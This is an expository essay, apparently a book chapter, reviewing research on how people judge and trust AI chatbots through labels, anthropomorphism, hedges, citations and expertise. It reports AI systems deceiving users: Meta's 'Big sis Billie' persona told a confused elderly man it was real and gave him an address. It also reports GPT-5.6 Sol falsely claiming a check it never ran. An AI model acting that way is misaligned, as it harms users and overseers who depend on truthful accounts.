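In some experiments, researchers tell people that an AI is helping them when there is no AI. Researchers call the resulting benefits a placebo effect, after the sham pills that make some patients feel better. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave word puzzles to 369 people in one experiment and 100 in another, and told them that an AI was adapting the task to help them. People expected to do better with the AI, and they still thought it had helped after they finished. Those who expected to do better also solved more puzzles, but this may be because good puzzle solvers expected to do well.

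A negative description doesn't reliably cancel this effect. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) had people identify letters that flashed up for a twentieth of a second. They told about half the participants that an AI would adjust the pace and had improved earlier users' performance, and told the rest that the AI was unreliable and risky and had made people perform worse. Both groups expected to do better with the AI switched on. Participants also performed slightly better when they believed it was active, which the researchers attributed, using a statistical model, to faster gathering of information. In an online repeat with 95 people, the negative description again failed to lower expectations.

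Together with the 24% in the mental health study, this suggests that people don't easily accept a negative description of an AI. Describing a bot as a "toddler" did lower expectations, perhaps because people can clearly picture what such a bot can't do. People told that a system is "risky" have to imagine for themselves what might go wrong, and they may not think of anything.

Higher expectations don't always change how people perform or what they think afterwards. von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and told them that AI was steadying the pointer. They staged a connection error to make the story convincing, and in one version they had people rest a hand on a fake sensor. The students expected to do better with the supposed AI, but they were no faster or more accurate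 with it, and they didn't find the mouse easier to use. With so few people, the experiment could have missed small effects. People also know what a mouse feels like, so they have less room to imagine improvements.

Falsely believing that an AI is helping can do harm if it makes people less careful. Kloft and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Villa and others in which people with high expectations of a sham AI aid made riskier decisions. A chatbot user with similar expectations might skip checking a reply because the product page advertised "expert-level" answers.

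### When the word "AI" raises trust and when it lowers it

People think less of medical advice when they believe AI was involved, whereas in the placebo studies AI involvement made them think better of a task. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) showed 2,280 people written answers to questions about topics such as giving up smoking and acid reflux. The text was the same whether it was attributed to a doctor, an AI, or an AI whose answers a doctor had revised. Readers found the advice more reliable and more empathetic when they thought it came from a doctor alone. In the second of the two experiments, they were also more willing to follow it.

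Readers rated advice with the joint label no higher than advice with the AI label. The joint label was the accurate one, because ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a doctor had edited them. Readers who marked the advice down for involving AI were therefore undertrusting advice that a doctor had checked.

The differences were small, around 0.3 of a standard deviation. Assuming roughly bell-shaped ratings, a randomly chosen reader from the doctor group would give a higher reliability rating than one from the AI group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. The labels also didn't change how many people saved a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice (19.3% for the doctor, 18.5% for the AI).

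Other studies find a similar preference. Adults in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* judged a doctor to be less competent, trustworthy and empathetic when told that the doctor used AI, even if only for administration. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* describes nine studies by Rubin and others, with 6,282 participants, in which people felt more supported by AI-written replies when they thought a human had written them. Mental health clinicians in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* also gave better ratings to advice they believed an expert had written, although they guessed at about chance level whether it came from an expert or an AI.

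The effect of the label depends partly on what people compare AI with. In the placebo studies the alternative was an unaided task or a plain mouse, so "AI" sounded like an added benefit, while in the medical studies it was a doctor, who has years of training and can lose their licence. von Felten and colleagues cite an experiment by Langer and others in which people thought the same system more competent when it was called "AI" than when it was called a "computer". Someone could consistently rank AI above a computer and below a doctor.

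The labels' effect also depended on what people were judging. The labels made no difference to how easy people found the medical advice to understand, but they did affect how empathetic it seemed. This makes sense, since part of what people value in a kind message is that someone took the trouble to write it. Someone who learns that no person wrote it has lost something real, even though the words are the same. But that loss is not evidence about whether the advice is correct.

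These experiments also asked people to judge advice given to somebody else, with its source printed beside it. A person with a rash at midnight has no doctor at hand. The alternative to a chatbot may be a search engine or no advice until Monday, so someone who prefers doctors in a survey may still follow the chatbot.

### Speaking for an airline and for a city

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about flights. The chatbot replied that customers could travel first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and then applied, but Air Canada refused. Its policy, which was on a web page linked in the chatbot's reply, didn't allow applications after travel.

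Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024, tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a remarkable submission. He wrote that the chatbot "is still just a part of Air Canada's website." He added that the airline hadn't explained why customers should trust one part of its site over another, or why they should have to check one against the other. He found that Air Canada had been negligent and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the reply, and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

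The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so nobody outside the company knows whether a language model made up the policy or someone entered it incorrectly. Either way, the reply was false, and Moffatt had good reason to take it as Air Canada's word. Ben may likewise be right that the shop is responsible for what its chatbot tells him, even if no employee has looked into his case.

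A company's backing can make it sensible to act on an answer without making the answer any more accurate. In the earlier example, Ana gained 1 if the refund was real and lost 4 if it wasn't, so she needed a probability above 0.8. Suppose she has an even chance of making the shop cover her whole loss when the reply is wrong. Her expected loss then falls from 4 to 2, and the threshold becomes

2 / (1 + 2) ≈ 0.67.

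The true probability of 0.7 is now high enough. This leaves out the trouble of getting the money, which took Moffatt 15 months. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts, so a customer elsewhere might not win.

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot, built with Microsoft's technology, to answer business owners' questions on the city's official website. In March 2024, reporters from the news site The Markup found that it was telling people to break the law. It wrote that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, and that shops could refuse cash, all of which are illegal in New York. The page warned that the chatbot might produce incorrect content, but when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes.

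The mayor, Eric Adams, admitted the chatbot made mistakes but kept it online, and the city strengthened the warnings. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it unusable and said he would shut it down to save money. The reporters had tested the chatbot themselves, so their findings don't show how many business owners followed its advice.

A mistaken official answer is more dangerous to the user in New York's case than in Air Canada's. An airline can honour a discount that its chatbot promised by mistake, but a city's chatbot can't make it legal for an employer to take tips, and a waiter whose tips were taken can still sue. A restaurant owner who expects to be protected because the answer came from the city's own website probably won't be.

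*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) proposes that people who trust their university may extend that trust to a chatbot that carries its branding. Trusting an official website is often reasonable, because institutions usually check what they publish. But when a chatbot on that website answers a question, nobody at the institution reads the answer before the user does.

### Social rules for machines

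A user can also treat the chatbot itself as the speaker. In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford argued that people apply social rules to computers without noticing. In one experiment, people took a lesson from a computer and then rated how well it had taught them. Those who answered on the same computer gave kinder ratings than those who answered on a different one or on paper, much as people rate a teacher more kindly to the teacher's face. When asked, the participants denied that they would ever be polite to a machine.

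Nass and Reeves concluded that people don't need to believe a computer is human to treat it like one. Language and turn-taking trigger social habits by themselves. More recent work also separates how people treat a system from what they believe about it. *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots* distinguishes automatic from deliberate attributions of a mind, which don't always occur together. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review that found users regularly ascribe beliefs and goals to systems they agree have none.

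Later studies have cast doubt on the politeness finding. In 2002 Goldstein and colleagues found no such politeness towards small handheld computers. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the original experiment with desktop computers and reported in 2023 that people no longer treated them as social partners. She suggested that the effect may only occur with technology that is still new to people. If she is right, it could also fade for chatbots as people get used to them. But her computers didn't converse, and a chatbot that remembers a user's birthday gives much stronger social cues than a 1990s tutoring program did. Her result therefore weakens the general rule but doesn't show how people treat chatbots.

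In 2007, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory of when people anthropomorphise, or attribute human traits to things that aren't human, based on three causes. People know far more about humans than about anything else, so they use that knowledge when something seems similar to a human. They want to explain and predict what is around them, and a mind is a convenient explanation for behaviour they can't predict. They also want company, so lonely people should be quicker to find it in a pet or a machine.

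A chatbot fits all three. It uses language, which only people did until recently. Its replies are hard to predict, and it is available at any hour. But the theory doesn't imply that people will trust whatever they humanise. In later research, Waytz and colleagues found that people whose computers broke down more often were more inclined to say that the computer had a mind of its own, which is usually a complaint.

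### Whether belief in a mind makes people follow advice

Many warnings about chatbots assume that people will trust a chatbot too much if they think it has a mind. There is some evidence for this. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) cites studies in which people trusted cars more when the cars had a name and a voice, and trusted shopping chatbots more when the chatbots seemed human. But a human-like design can make a machine seem more intelligent as well as more capable of feeling, so these studies don't show which impression produces the trust.

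Colombatto and colleagues asked 410 US adults how capable they thought ChatGPT was of ten mental states related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, and ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness. The average rating was 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience. When asked directly, 57% allowed at least some possibility that ChatGPT was conscious. The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw a choice attributed to ChatGPT and could change their own.

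When ChatGPT's advice disagreed with their answer, people switched 58% of the time. Those who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT switched more often, while those who attributed more experience to it, such as emotions, switched slightly less often. There was strong evidence against the idea that people who saw ChatGPT as more conscious followed its advice more. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may think of a machine with emotions as moody or biased, which would make it a worse source for factual questions such as the population of Colombia.

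People who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general. Their answers supported the usual warning that seeing a mind in a chatbot leads to overtrust, but their choices did not.

The experiment shows who follows advice, but it was not quite a test of overtrust, because following the advice didn't make people less accurate overall. The advice actually came from earlier participants, who were right 62.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the current ones before they saw it (62.7%). Each question had only two possible answers, so one side had to be right in every disagreement, and the near-equal scores mean that the advice was right in about half of them. Switching therefore made almost no difference to accuracy, and the current participants' final score was 63.1%. The experiment also measured existing beliefs rather than changing them, so it can't prove that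 believing in ChatGPT's intelligence caused people to switch.

Experiments that change people's beliefs give better evidence about cause. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 470 people either watched a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. Those who saw the companion video attributed more emotional and cognitive abilities to the models. But those who saw the tool video trusted the models' output most, at 4.77 out of 7, compared with 4.31 for the companion video.

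Nine months later, 604 new participants answered hard factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot that was wrong half the time. They gave the same answer as the chatbot in about 75% of cases, and this hardly varied with the video they had watched (77% for the companion video, 75% for the machine video and 74% for the tool video). Much of this reliance was misplaced, since they agreed with wrong answers at least as often as with right ones, but the companion video didn't significantly increase it.

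The machine video had one effect, which was to make people less likely to go along with replies that contradicted themselves. Half of the replies did so, for example by stating that divers could visit a sunken city and then that diving there was banned. People who had seen the video went along with 57% of these replies, compared with 62% across all groups. Knowing how the model worked may have made them quicker to treat a contradiction as a fault.

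For factual questions, people are more likely to overtrust a chatbot because they think it is intelligent than because they think it has feelings. Two other studies also suggest this. University students in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) based their trust mainly on expertise and predictability, and human-likeness was among the least important factors. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, five days of friendly chat made people think AI had more empathy but did not change their trust in it.

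Colombatto and colleagues point out that emotional matters could be different. A user who asks whether to leave a partner may care a lot whether the adviser can feel anything. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), people who used AI for emotional support described it as a sort of artificial human, with both human and machine qualities. One thought Claude "actually cares about people", while another couldn't trust an AI as she would a person because she knew its words were generated. Both could probably tell a chatbot from a human easily, but they might weigh its advice very differently.

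### A persona taken for a person

A few users believe a real person is writing to them. In 2023 Meta launched a set of AI characters with celebrities' faces, and one of these later became "Big sis Billie", a chatty young woman on Facebook Messenger. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey, set out to visit her in New York. He had had a stroke some years before, and his family had noticed he was becoming confused. He fell on his way to the train, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

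Reuters published an investigation that August, based on messages his family had found. The chatbot had flirted with him, repeatedly assured him that it was real, invited him to its flat and given him a street address and a door code. Meta declined to comment on his death or to explain why it let chatbots tell users that they were real people.

Wongbandue's illness made him unusually vulnerable, and his case doesn't show how often people make this mistake. But the chatbot's messages also misled him. He sensibly asked whether Billie was real and got a false answer. Billie also gave him an address and a door code, specific details that people normally take as evidence because a person who gives them expects a visitor to use them. The chat opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen.

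## Judging what a chatbot knows by human signs of competence

Detail can make a speaker seem knowledgeable, just as an address and a door code made Billie seem real. Someone who can explain for five minutes, without hesitating, why a heat pump has iced up has probably worked on heat pumps. People also assume that an electrician who has just rewired a house can change a fuse. In people, fluency, detail, confidence and success at hard tasks tend to go with knowledge, because they are difficult to fake for long.

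Users judge chatbots by the same signs of competence they look for in people. Gulati and Oliver attribute this partly to the halo effect, in which one good quality, such as fluent wording, leads people to assume others, such as accuracy. They also point to authority bias, in which users assume a system is right because it appears knowledgeable.

As with a feeling of being understood, a sign of competence is weak evidence of knowledge if it appears almost as often when the knowledge is missing. People who know nothing about heat pumps can rarely give a fluent, detailed answer about them, but a chatbot might give one in 95% of cases where it is right and 90% of cases where it is wrong. A user who was 50% sure that the chatbot was right should become only 51% sure after seeing such an answer. These rates are hypothetical, but several experiments have measured how much people learn from the way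 an answer reads.

### What readers learn from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and the researchers recorded the probability that each model assigned to the option it chose. A small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to "true" when they then asked it whether each answer was true. Chatbot users don't normally see these probabilities. To measure people's confidence, the researchers had participants read each question with the model's explanation and estimate the chance that the answer was right.

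To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the answers into bands by confidence. In each band they took the difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers, to get the calibration error. The calibration gap is the users' error minus the model's. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The discrimination gap is the model's score minus the users' score.

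Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. It is 80% confident in five answers and gets four of them right, and it is 40% confident in the other five and gets two right. Its calibration error is zero, and its discrimination is 0.71 if ties count as half. A user reads the ten explanations, which are equally polished, and is 90% sure of five answers and 80% sure of the rest. Three answers in each group are right. The user's calibration error is the average of 0.3 and 0.2, or 0.25, and their discrimination is 0.5. The calibration gap between user and model is 0.25, and the discrimination gap is 0.21.

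The two gaps need different remedies. If the user gains 1 by acting on a right answer and loses 2 by acting on a wrong one, acting is worthwhile only when the answer is more than two-thirds likely to be right. The user acts on all ten answers, six right and four wrong, and ends up with 6 − 8 = −2. A general warning that lowers the user's confidence to 60% on every answer prevents this loss, but only because the user then acts on none of them. Someone who could see the model's confidence would act on only the five answers at 80% and gain 4 − 2 = 2.

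In the experiment, the models' own confidence had discrimination scores between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, and they tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may explain part of that overestimate. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone used to better answers would look overconfident in this test even if they weren't overconfident in daily life. The choice of questions is a less likely explanation for people's low discrimination scores, because the models' own confidence scored much higher on the same questions.

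Another 179 people read explanations that the researchers varied in length and wording. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest just gave the answer with a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident after long explanations than after short ones, and least confident after the bare phrase. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare phrase.

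Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations convey so little of its uncertainty. Developers tune models on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. A model also writes its explanation after selecting an answer, and may then produce whatever text best fits that answer. The researchers did not test either idea directly.

The researchers also simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its confidence, by keeping only the ratings in which the two happened to agree. Both gaps narrowed, but people's answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because most of them knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer when they doubted the model's.

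### What "I'm not sure" does to an answer

People rely less on an answer when it is hedged. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports a trivia task in which people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it came with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time with "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% of the time with "I am certain it's". The figure for the neutral phrase "I would answer it's" was 68%, so people mostly relied on an answer unless its wording discouraged them. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments for each phrase.

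Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges in AI answers to medical questions. They gave 404 people eight yes/no questions that few laypeople could answer from memory, and let them use the internet. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which were taken almost unchanged from Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the eight answers were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for another, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

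| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with impersonal hedges | AI with first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Gave the right answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.80 | 3.66 |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |

Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges significantly lowered people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. The study doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones, because the two groups differed significantly only in their willingness to use the system. Much of the overreliance also remained with hedges. On questions the AI got wrong, people answered 65% correctly without AI, 33% when they saw its answers without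 hedges, and 52% when the answer carried a first-person hedge.

Kim and colleagues placed hedges at random, regardless of whether the answer was right, so the hedges led people to doubt some right answers as well as some wrong ones. An impersonal hedge raised people's accuracy from 33% to 48% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 95% to 83% when the AI was right. At those rates, random impersonal hedges improve overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 43% of the time. A first-person hedge lowered accuracy less when the AI was right, from 92% to 89%, and would improve overall accuracy above an error rate of about 26%. Both thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis, but most chatbots in use probably have lower error rates than these on ordinary questions. For such chatbots, hedges help only if they appear mainly on wrong answers.

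Although the hedges were assigned at random, participants found reasons for them, as Garfinkel's students had for random answers. Of the 186 people in the hedged groups, 102 thought the AI couldn't answer the question properly, for example because it had found conflicting sources. A few thought it was avoiding liability or wanted them to do more research.

People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures, even though a number is more exact than a phrase. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed eight chatbot users designs with labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the number as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and several switched between meanings during the interview. One woman thought high confidence meant that the system had already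 double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. In a later experiment with 5,151 people, labels showing confidence or sources had only small effects on participants' views of a chatbot, and these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct.

### A conversational manner and a list of sources

An adviser who talks easily and responds to the details of a question usually seems to know the subject. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational manner makes false information more believable. They told 477 participants that the study was helping to test a new health assistant. Each participant sent it a question from a list and got an answer containing misinformation, in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer, according to McVerry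 (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

Liao and Sundar explain the result by the negative machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgments and can't detect emotions. A conversational style made people less inclined to apply the rule, and they trusted the assistant more. The rule has little bearing on factual questions such as whether ginger cures cancer, but it seems to have protected people anyway by making them feel more distant from the machine.

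That explanation is slightly at odds with the population quiz in the previous section, where people who credited ChatGPT with more feelings followed its advice slightly less often. But the quiz recorded choices about plain facts, while Liao and Sundar asked how credible health advice seemed, and people may want some human judgment in a health adviser. A chatty style could also make an assistant seem more intelligent, and people in the quiz who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent did follow its advice more often. Liao and Sundar varied the style and not the heuristic itself, so the effect of style is better established than the reason for it.

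The same experiment tested a button that let users check whether evidence supported the answer. Some people could choose whether to click it, some had to click it before they could continue, some saw only a small icon warning of possible errors, and the rest saw neither. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked the button. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and the icon alone didn't reduce it. People who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with, but that can't explain why trust also fell among those who had to click.

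Yazan (2026) likewise found that a warm conversational style made people agree with a chatbot more often when it was wrong. Participants could check its answers with a web search or by asking another AI system. Whether they did so depended mainly on their existing views of chatbots and very little on the answer itself. Those who consulted other AI systems were more accurate, but those who used web search were not. Since participants chose how to check, this may reflect differences between the people who chose each method rather than an effect of the method.

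Citations are normally a sign of care, because a writer who gives a source expects that somebody may look it up. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from a commercial chatbot with no citations, one citation or five. Some of the citations were relevant and others were random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because they found the sources were poor, or perhaps because they were already suspicious. Either is possible, since the researchers recorded who checked but didn't assign anyone to do it.

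Many people evidently use a citation without opening it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw AI answers clicked at least one link for only 31% to 35% of the questions, depending on the group. Yet for 64% to 72% of the questions, they reported basing their own answer partly on reading the linked sources. One participant wrote that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, "then I assumed it was the right answer." Reading the title is better than not checking at all, but it can't show whether the page contradicts its title or adds an important exception.

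### From one task to the next

Users also judge a chatbot by what they have seen it do. This matters more for chatbots than for most tools, because no one can try a chatbot on everything it might have to do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied how people generalize from the answers they have seen. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then estimated again. The researchers collected nearly 19,000 such examples across 79 kinds of task.

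For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, a small language model could learn to predict the changes. The fitted model predicted that a right answer about a television sitcom would hardly affect people's expectations about arithmetic, but a wrong answer in chemistry would affect their expectations about metabolism. It also predicted that wrong answers would change people's minds more often than right ones (46% of the time against 32%).

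These inferences would work reasonably well for a student, but they failed with Llama 2, a model from Meta. After it correctly answered a question about consumption and saving, people had higher expectations of it on a line of arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. It also worked out which positions some football players were in after several swaps, but failed a puzzle with almost the same wording.

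Such failures can make a more capable model the worse choice. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user who tries the weaker model gives it only arithmetic, but one who tries the stronger model concludes that it can do all of mathematics and gives it all three kinds of question, including the single-variable calculus it gets wrong.

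Suppose there are ten questions of each kind, a right answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses *C*. The weaker model then earns 10, and the stronger one earns

20 − 10*C*,

which is less than 10 whenever *C* is greater than 1. If a wrong answer costs 4, as in Ana's case, the stronger model's total is −20. It does at least as well as the weaker model on every single question. All the harm comes from the ten questions that the user would never have given to the weaker one.

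Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. They scored how well people's expectations fitted each model's results, giving wrong answers more weight when they assumed mistakes were more serious. With equal weights, GPT-4 had the best score, at 0.569, and a small model called Alpaca had the worst, at 0.466. With weights suited to a user who must be 99% sure before relying on a model, GPT-4 scored lower than Alpaca, at 0.379 against 0.392.

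That reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds. The difference is tiny, and the expectations came from the fitted model, not from people who had used GPT-4 or Alpaca. Also, because the score is a proportion, it leaves out how many questions a model gets wrong. At the 99% setting, it mostly reflects how much people doubt the model on those questions. GPT-4 answers more questions correctly, so its users could still lose less overall. The result does suggest that people foresee a strong model's mistakes no better than a weak one's, but it doesn't show that they would be safer with the weak one.

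In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose that people expect problems that are hard for humans to be hard for AI, which they call human projection. To test this, they measured how many people failed each of 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of the problems, while people solved 67%. How hard a problem was for people was unrelated to whether ChatGPT solved it.

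Participants who had to predict ChatGPT's results, however, expected it to do worse on problems that more people failed. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, they put ChatGPT's chances about 3 points lower. That is about half the 6.5-point drop among participants who predicted a random person's results. They also drew conclusions about ChatGPT from single results, as a teacher might about a pupil. A failure on an easy problem lowered their expectations more than a failure on a hard one, and a success on a hard problem raised them more than a success on an easy one.

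People don't quickly unlearn this through experience. In another experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a human or to an AI, then saw whether their choice had solved it. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to give the AI only the hard problems. Yet after 60 rounds, 34% of those who had used an AI with a name and a typing effect chose it for both kinds, compared with 15% of those who had been told the AI was a neutral "black box". Those who chose it for both had seen it beat people at hard problems and probably assumed that it must also beat them at easy ones.

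Projection can also lead to undertrust. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and children. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where in the car to put the seat is useless but understandable, because a person could have misunderstood the question that way. An answer about baby food is equally useless and much stranger. Parents who saw strange mistakes lost 75% more trust than those who saw understandable ones, and fewer wanted a link to the chatbot afterwards (39% against 49%), although Dewey was highly accurate. Their reaction was not foolish, because the experiment covered only one chatbot and doesn't rule out that strange mistakes are a sign of low accuracy in others.

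ChatGPT also once passed a business-school exam but miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". Newer models get most of these old examples right, but their ability is still uneven by human standards. Models can now prove hard theorems, yet in 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol falsely reported a computation and a check in a research draft, as mentioned earlier. A mathematician who can do the research can easily run the check, or admit that she hasn't. This error was harder to notice than a wrong letter count, because a reader couldn't see that the check was missing, and the quality of the mathematics around it would have been a reason not to look.

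### How far the signs hold for machines

These signs are still slightly informative in a chatbot. People who read ordinary explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment did slightly better than chance, but the models' own confidence was a much better guide. One method, called semantic entropy, puts the same question to a model several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. A model that gives a different date of birth for the same person each time is probably guessing. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average discrimination of 0.79 for this method across 30 combinations of models and tasks.

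Even so, filtering out mistakes also removes many right answers. The same paper gives the example of a model that has well-calibrated confidence and answers 25% of questions wrongly. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding the least certain answers, the model has to discard more than half of its right ones. Out of 100 questions, the user would then get at most about 37 right answers, two wrong ones, and no answer to the other 60 or so. Few developers would want to sell such a chatbot. The paper reports that most leading models seldom decline to answer, so users get more answers but also more errors.

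Those figures are about confidence that software extracts from a model, and a chatbot's phrase "I'm fairly sure" may not reflect it. Kim and colleagues cite research in which the confidence or doubt that models expressed in words often matched their accuracy poorly. Steyvers and colleagues cite evidence that asking a model to state its confidence works less well than reading its internal probabilities. These studies, like the one behind the figure of 0.79, tested models from 2024 or earlier, and current models may express their confidence better. To interpret the phrase, users would need to know how often a particular chatbot's "fairly sure" answers are right, and few can find out.

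A user who has seen a chatbot prove a theorem also has some reason to expect more of it on other tasks. When Vafa and colleagues gave right and wrong answers equal weight, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 better than they fitted any of the smaller models, perhaps because people tend to expect success and GPT-4 succeeds more often. But results on the task at hand are better evidence, and people can learn from them if they don't assume that the machine's abilities are arranged like a person's. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, 73% of those who had used the "black box" ended up giving the AI only the hard problems, compared with 55% of those who had used the AI with a name.

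## How the user's own knowledge and beliefs affect the reading

Someone who knows a subject well has less need to judge an answer by how it sounds. A pharmacist can compare the dose a chatbot suggests with the one she dispenses every week, and an electrician can recognize a dangerous repair. Knowledge therefore protects people from overtrust to some extent. But users also bring opinions, suspicions and hopes to a conversation, and a chatbot's reply can seem to confirm them.

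### What experts miss

In an experiment published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong after a wrong suggestion.

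Chatbots can mislead doctors in the same way. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, with ChatGPT's advice to consult if they wished. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Half of them, chosen at random, got sound advice throughout, and the other half got advice with errors planted in three of the six cases. The first group scored 85% on average and the second 73%. The loss on the three cases with errors was probably about twice the overall gap, since the other three had none. Because the groups were random, the trial shows that the errors caused the lower scores. It doesn't show how much worse people without medical training would have done.

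Looking for errors isn't always enough either. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people grade answers from several anonymous language models over three rounds. The graders often confused correctness with other qualities, such as relevance or consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and accepted wrong answers that were well written.

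Users must also be confident enough to trust their own knowledge when it conflicts with the chatbot's answer. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews several studies of this. In a survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work, those who trusted it more reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. But in an experiment with 249 people, those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken. Confidence makes people resist AI advice whether or not they know better, so it helps only when it is justified. AI can also change how confident people are. In a randomised experiment, people's confidence in their own judgments moved towards the confidence the AI expressed, and it stayed there after the AI was no longer involved.

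Knowledge also affects what users learn from experience, because they notice more errors in subjects they know well. Suppose a chatbot gets 20% of its answers wrong in both tax law and gardening. An accountant who notices three-quarters of the tax errors but only a tenth of the gardening errors will see mistakes in 15% of the tax answers and 2% of the gardening answers, and may conclude that the chatbot is much better at gardening. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 14% of chatbot users weren't sure whether they had ever met a hallucination. One wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

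### Understanding AI

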